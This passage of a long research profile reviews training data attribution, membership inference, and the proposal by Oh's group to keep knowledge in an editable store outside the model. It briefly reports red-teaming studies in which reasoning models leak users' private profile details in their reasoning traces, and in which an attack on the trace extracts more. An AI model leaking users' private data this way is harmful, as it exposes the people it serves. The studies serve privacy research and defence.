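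In the digit experiment with random starts, none of the approximations' average scores correlated with those from actual retraining. They correlated instead with the effect of one additional training step on the example, which changes a finished model only slightly, whereas retraining without the example can produce a quite different model. Most experiments did contain some pairs of examples with a steady effect, and the researchers advised trusting attribution only for such pairs.

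The exact p-values need some caution because several of the averages are above 0.5, the average a well-calibrated test would give if no example had any influence. This is probably because the test compares every model trained with an example to every model trained without it, including models from different starting points. Comparing only models with the same starting point would cancel part of the noise. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what makes attribution noisier than about how often it fails in practice, where datasets are also far larger.

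### What people want from attribution

Two further studies looked at whether anybody had a use for the scores. For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, including Oh, interviewed six developers and four end-users of machine learning in fields such as health care, human resources and self-driving cars. They found the participants through their own contacts and spoke to each for 30 to 60 minutes.

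None of the ten knew of TDA. The developers spent much of their time on data and wanted help finding wrong labels, missing values and unusual examples. One doubted that any single example would be informative in a large dataset. The end-users wanted to know when to trust a system and how to ask a chatbot better questions. A doctor was curious about the training data but called looking into it "a luxury" for which there was no time.

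In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) used the same interviews to design a survey of 31 developers. Each participant examined one error by a bird classifier and one by a credit-scoring model, then set up a debugging tool to give the most useful information. They could choose to see the effect of removing training examples, relabelling them or giving them ten times the weight, and could view between one and ten examples.

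Nobody chose to see a single example, and 64% of the choices were for ten, the maximum. For the action, 39% were for extra weight, 38% for removal and 23% for relabelling. The preferred action depended on what each person believed had caused the error. For example, someone who thought the training data had too few birds of one species would want to add more. The standard definition, which removes one example, matched none of the choices.

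The sample was small and came partly from the researchers' contacts, and some participants tried every setting and submitted the one that improved the model most. The tool allowed groups of at most ten examples, so the survey can't show how large a group people would have liked. Participants still clearly preferred groups, and using groups may also help with the noise, since removing ten examples usually changes a model more than removing one.

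### Text without a source

Retraining a language model without each of its training documents in turn would take far too much computation. In *Un-Attributability*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) searched for outputs that resemble nothing in the training data, instead of tracing outputs back to training documents. Nguyen and Oh jointly supervised the work. The team used SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small language models whose training data is public.

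The researchers split the data into passages of up to 512 tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computed an embedding for each. The passages and their index take up about 20 terabytes. For each output, the software retrieved the 100 nearest passages, and a more precise model compared them with the output piece by piece. Even newly written human text resembles something in a collection this large, so the researchers divided each output's similarity score by the average score of human text from outside the training data. An output with a ratio below 1 counts as more novel than human writing. For example, if the output scores 0.60 and the human text averages 0.75, the ratio is 0.8.

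When SmolLM continued the opening of a human document, its text was about as novel as the human continuation. Without an opening to continue, both model families produced text closer to their training data. Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, made SmolLM2's output more novel on all three benchmarks. Smaller SmolLM2 models also produced more novel text than larger ones, which fits earlier evidence that large models memorise more.

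Nonsense would also score as novel, so for questions with known answers, Davydov and colleagues counted only correct responses. However, one answer they present as correct and more novel looks more like an error. For a question about swallowing gum, the tuned model produced a warning about a blockage, while the reference answer is that the gum passes through the digestive system. In a separate check, one person judged which of two answers was more novel and agreed with the measure on 83% of 149 questions.

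### Attribution and accountability

Oh and co-authors have named accountability as one use of attribution. The textbook mentions auditing private data and crediting original authors. Nguyen, Seo and Oh suggested that people might contest a model's decision if the training data behind it turned out to be poor, but advised against trusting scores with high variance. Davydov and colleagues hope to inform debates about intellectual property, but note that similarity does not capture causal influence.

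Suppose a novelist demands payment on the grounds that their book shaped a chatbot's answer. The experiments suggest that one leave-one-out score would be weak evidence for either side, since another training run might reverse its sign and noise can hide a real influence. A similarity search would also be inconclusive, because a close match may be one of many texts that contain the same fact, and the lack of a match doesn't prove that the book had no effect. Checking the training data can settle the simpler question of whether the developer used the book at all.

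Newer methods are more faithful, largely because they address a narrower question. *MAGIC* (2025), by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, traces the effect of each example through an entire training run. When the researchers removed a random 1% of the data, their predictions correlated almost perfectly with the real outcome, while the correlation for older methods was often below 0.4. Removing 20% made the predictions less accurate.

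Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, also study a single run. They estimate what would have happened if one training step had skipped an example and everything else had stayed the same. Earlier methods assumed a simpler training algorithm than AdamW, which most developers use. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 for the language model GPT-2 in the best case. For Llama 3.2-1B, a newer model with about a billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 when training took small steps, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 when it took larger ones.

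These results are compatible with the doubts raised in 2023, because fixing the random start and the data order removes the noise that Nguyen and colleagues measured. The single training run is arguably the right thing to study in a dispute about a model that a company has already released. But the calculation requires the order of the data and the model's state throughout training, which outsiders rarely have, so the novelist would depend on the developer's records. A developer who wants to know whether removing a document will fix the next model, trained from a new random start, still has to consider the whole distribution across training runs.

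In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that computing the curvature correction more accurately can significantly improve attribution. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) score groups of examples by how much a prediction's entropy rises without them. This method gives credit for reducing the model's uncertainty but not for noisy labels. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging attribution by whether it helps developers choose data for a model's initial training, a more practical standard than agreement with retraining.

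Oh's group, Scalable Trustworthy AI, has meanwhile turned to storing knowledge outside the model, which would avoid the need for such estimates. Its current website lists "training data attribution by design" among the expected benefits.

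## The case for separating knowledge from reasoning, and the move to KAIST

In a 2026 talk, after moving to KAIST's Kim Jaechul Graduate School of AI, Oh presented the plan to store knowledge outside the model. His group kept its name, Scalable Trustworthy AI, and several of its members. It still lists Nguyen and Uselis, two of its first doctoral students. Applicants now apply through KAIST's graduate admissions. Truong, who completed a master's degree at KAIST in 2025, joined as a doctoral student for spring 2026.

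Some ties to Tübingen remain. The group's website shows the logos of the University of Tübingen, its AI center and a local doctoral school, and the university's staff directory still listed Oh in July 2026. The listing may be out of date, so it doesn't prove that Oh still holds a post there.

Another tie is Parameter Lab, a Tübingen start-up that develops tools to audit large AI models for privacy, copyright compliance and false statements. *Parameter Lab*, an entry in the start-up directory of the German research consortium Cyber Valley, lists Oh as a founder with Young Hwa Park and Martin Gubri. Oh's biography for a 2025 talk mentions only an advisory role. Park was chief executive when the company joined Cyber Valley's start-up network in 2023, according to the consortium's *Parameter Lab enables a responsible AI evolution*.

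Gubri and interns at Parameter Lab worked with Oh and Yun on two of the privacy studies described below, and NAVER funded both studies. Evidence that language models leak data benefits a company that audits these models. The researchers published their code, so others can check the results.

### Trust and productivity

Oh argues that a lack of trust is holding back the economic benefits of AI. On the KAIST page for the course *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Oh calls trustworthiness "one of the remaining hurdles for AI deployment". Oh puts it more strongly in a copy of the personal homepage on another site, calling it "the last barrier to the AI productivity revolution".

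Calling trustworthiness the last barrier implies that no others remain. That claim is easier to defend if trustworthiness is defined broadly, and on the homepage it includes being "aligned with human intent" as well as being reliable and explainable. By that definition, a system that misunderstands its user is also untrustworthy.

Oh used the word more narrowly in an online seminar in August 2025, *Deploying General AI in the Private World*, hosted from Heidelberg. Oh named three obstacles to using general-purpose AI in everyday work:

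- telling a machine what people want in enough detail
- managing the feedback by which people correct and debug it
- ensuring privacy, legal compliance and trustworthiness

In 2026 Oh revised the list for a technology fair in South Korea. The abstract in KAIST's *AI EXPO KOREA 2026* divides the obstacles into human-to-machine communication, machine-to-human communication, and privacy and security. Oh suggested modular and agent-based designs for the first, and explainability and data attribution for the second. The abstract ends by presenting the separation of knowledge from intelligence as "a new direction".

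On its Tübingen-era site, Scalable Trustworthy AI named political polarisation, unfair treatment of minorities and threats to liberty as harms. Neither abstract mentions catastrophic risk from AI, nor do the overviews on the group's websites. In these texts, Oh and the group treat regulation mainly as a requirement products must meet. For example, they say models are so hard to edit that complying with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is impractical. They don't argue for or against particular laws.

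Weak productivity figures are compatible with Oh's view. US output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, but a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder showed growth of only 0.2% over the year, according to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2026). The economist Jason Furman also found only weak signs of productivity gains from AI in "The AI Boom's Two Engines" (November 2026).

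These figures can't show that trust is the cause. The *Taipei Times* commentary instead blames the kind of work that AI automates. Some organisations also use AI heavily despite its unsolved trust problems. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's language model, Claude, was writing over 90% of the company's code.

Programmers can test code before they rely on it, which makes trust less important. Oh's course rules similarly allow students to use language models, but students are responsible for every error and must be able to explain their work. A more modest version of Oh's claim, that distrust limits how much checking people can safely skip, seems plausible. It would matter most in work that is slow or expensive to check.

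Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, also described distrust as the main barrier to adoption when he spoke to a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He recommended building tools for specific purposes instead of one system for everything, whereas Oh's group would keep the general model and change where it gets its facts.

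### The proposal

The group calls its proposal knowledge-intelligence separation. It responds to several faults of current language models, which invent facts, do not learn easily after their initial training, are hard to correct and leak private information. They also take too much computation to train and personalise.

The group traces many of these problems to storing facts in the model's parameters. Training spreads each fact over many parameters that also help to store other facts, so deleting a single parameter can't remove a person's address, for example. The group would put knowledge into external modules that people can read and edit, and leave reasoning and generalisation in the model.

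For example, if a hospital changed the recommended dose of a drug, staff could update one entry in the store without retraining the model. If a patient asked the hospital to delete a record, staff could remove it the same way. The software could also log which entries it used for each answer, which is roughly what the group means by attribution "by design".

A log shows what the model read, but not whether the entry changed the answer. To find that out, one could remove the entry and ask again. If *θ* is the model's parameters, *D* the store, *d*<sub>*j*</sub> one entry and *L* the loss on an answer *z*, the entry's contribution is

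*τ*(*d*<sub>*j*</sub>, *z*) = *L*(*z*; *θ*, *D* without *d*<sub>*j*</sub>) − *L*(*z*; *θ*, *D*)

This resembles the leave-one-out score for training examples, but the parameters stay the same, so it requires no retraining and has no noise from random starts. It would be a large improvement for facts in the store, but it would not help trace the influence of the data that taught the model to reason.

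The group cites as a precedent the separation of code from data, which its website dates to the 1960s and Oh's 2026 abstract to "50 years ago". For example, a payroll program reads salaries from a file, so a clerk can enter a pay rise without changing the program. The comparison shows why separating knowledge from reasoning would be useful. It is weak evidence that this is possible, because programmers decide what belongs in the program and what belongs in the file, while a language model learns facts and ways of reasoning from the same sentences, without labels to tell them apart.

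### What the parameters reveal

Oh's earlier work supports the premise that a model's parameters can leak private information, though the risk varies greatly. In 2023, Siwon Kim, Yun, Oh and others presented ProPILE, a tool that lets people test whether a language model reveals their personal details.

In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) looked for a subtler sign of training data. Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. A model tends to predict text it has trained on better than other text, but the difference is usually tiny.

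Some earlier studies had reported success at telling training texts from texts written after the model's training data ended. A detector could do this by relying on recent topics, a shortcut like those Oh had studied at NAVER. When researchers instead split texts from the same sources at random, detectors did little better than chance.

Puerto and colleagues also used random splits but tested much larger amounts of text. Their main model was Pythia 6.9B, which has 6.9 billion parameters and public training data. They combined several existing measures of predictability into a score for each passage, then compared the scores from a whole document or collection with those from texts known to be outside the training data.

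The table shows how often a randomly chosen text from the training data scored higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing would give 50%.

| | Scientific papers | Hacker News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Paragraph | 52.8% | 51.1% | 52.3% |
| Document | 69.7% | 51.3% | 56.0% |
| 500 documents | 94.3% | 70.9% | 84.4% |

Large collections help because random variation averages out while a small, consistent difference remains. Suppose a training passage scores higher than a non-training passage 53% of the time. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the average of 100 training passages would exceed the average of 100 non-training passages about 77% of the time. Real passages are not independent, so the gain is usually smaller.

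Even 500 documents were not always enough for reliable detection. Results for Hacker News, a discussion site, varied between runs with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. Detection stayed at chance for computer code from GitHub.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) tested a more powerful method that trains many extra models for comparison. It worked on language models with up to a billion parameters, but its score on the same scale stayed below 70% in practical settings.

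A newspaper with thousands of articles therefore has a better chance than a novelist with one book of showing that a developer used its work. Someone worried about a single sentence would learn almost nothing from these methods. But even when they fail to detect a sentence, a model may still reproduce it in reply to the right question.

Detection was much easier after a model had been trained further on a small dataset, as companies often do to adapt a model. When Puerto and colleagues trained a smaller Pythia model further on Wikipedia articles, detection for collections of 500 reached 99.7%, compared with about 65% for articles from its original training. In another model trained further on question-answering data, they could detect single questions 79.3% of the time.

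This is a good argument for the group's proposal. A company that keeps its documents in an external store avoids leaving this trace in the parameters, as long as the documents don't also enter the training data.

### Private data in the reasoning

An external store would not prevent every leak. Many recent language models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. Users often don't see the trace, and developers may assume that private information in it is safe.

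Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, tested that assumption with 13 models acting as personal assistants. They invented 20 people, each with a profile of 26 items such as name, age and health conditions. For each of eight situations, including booking a restaurant or a medical appointment, they asked whether the assistant should share each item. For example, a doctor may need the user's age, but a restaurant usually doesn't.

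The researchers told the models to replace private details in their reasoning with placeholders such as "<name>". Most of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in less than 1% of their traces, and the best did so in about 5%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained private data.

When Green and colleagues made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers with an improper disclosure fell by about 10 percentage points on average, but the share of reasoning traces containing private data rose by about 12 points. Two of the models also became less likely to share information that the task required.

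The reasoning trace doesn't always stay hidden. Models continued reasoning in the final answer in 5.55% of cases on average, and the worst model did so in 26.4%. An attack on the trace exposed at least one additional private detail in about a quarter of cases.

Removing private details from the trace before the models answered made their answers about 3 points more private on average, but reduced the share of appropriate information the models provided by about 8 points.

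The experiment used invented profiles, openly available models and mostly single questions, so the rates may differ in real products. But the problem has persisted in newer models. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports that, in four families of reasoning models, 3% to 49% of replies revealed protected information only in the reasoning.

The private details in Green and colleagues' experiment came from the prompt, not the parameters. An external store that passes facts to the model as text would also put them in the prompt, so separating knowledge from reasoning would not prevent this kind of leak. It could even make such leaks more common, because the model would receive more of its information through the prompt.

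Unlike parameters, a store can protect an entry by withholding it. In the experiment, the assistant received the whole profile every time, whereas a store could withhold the user's age for a restaurant booking. A person or program would still have to decide what each task requires. That is difficult, since misjudging the situation was the most common cause of leaks in the final answers the researchers examined, at about 40%.

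### Remembered and supplied facts

Editing the store also achieves little if the model's answers don't change. A model trained on the old dose of a drug may still give that dose when the store contains the new one. The group studied such conflicts in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Realistic Knowledge Conflicts* (2024), using real documents that contradicted a model's wrong answers. Models adopted the correct answer more often than earlier work had suggested, but they were more likely to fail when the document also contained their original wrong answer. That could easily happen in practice, because a notice about a new dose will often mention the old one.

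*Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) describes a design that leaves less of this choice to the language model. The system learns how much weight to give several sources of knowledge for each word. The design excludes an editable store from this weighting because the store may be empty during training, and the system could learn to ignore it. Instead, the system separately checks whether a retrieved fact answers the question and, if so, inserts it directly. New facts take effect without retraining, but a mistaken check can still block a correct fact or admit an irrelevant one.

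A deeper objection is that knowledge and reasoning may not be separable. A doctor who sees a tired patient with darkened skin may suspect Addison's disease, a hormone disorder, and then look up the details. Someone who knew no medicine wouldn't know what to look up. Much of what people call good reasoning consists of knowing which facts are relevant, so a model stripped of facts might reason badly even if it could look up any fact it wanted.

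The best reply is that the separation doesn't have to be complete. Developers could leave general knowledge in the model and move out only facts that change, concern private individuals or need a source. *Mixture-of-Memories* follows this approach by keeping stable knowledge in trained components and changeable facts in the store.

Other researchers have shown that a model can rely on external facts from the start of training. Ordinary retrieval systems, by contrast, give documents to a model that has already memorised many facts. *Co-LMLM* (2026) builds on "limited memory" language models, whose developers move factual knowledge into an editable database during initial training so that the model learns to look facts up. In *ExplicitLM*, Yu and Zheng (2025) built a model with a memory bank of about a million readable entries and reported competitive performance. The model found the relevant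 entry more often when its answer was right, though easy questions may be easier both to look up and to answer.

Finding the right entry remains a weak point. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) reports a small pilot in which splitting an agent's information across separate stores helped only when queries reached the correct one.

These systems make a partial separation credible, but it brings only part of the promised benefit. Hospital staff could correct a drug's dose in the store, but if the model had learned a false idea of how the kidneys clear the drug, they would still have to find and fix it in the parameters.
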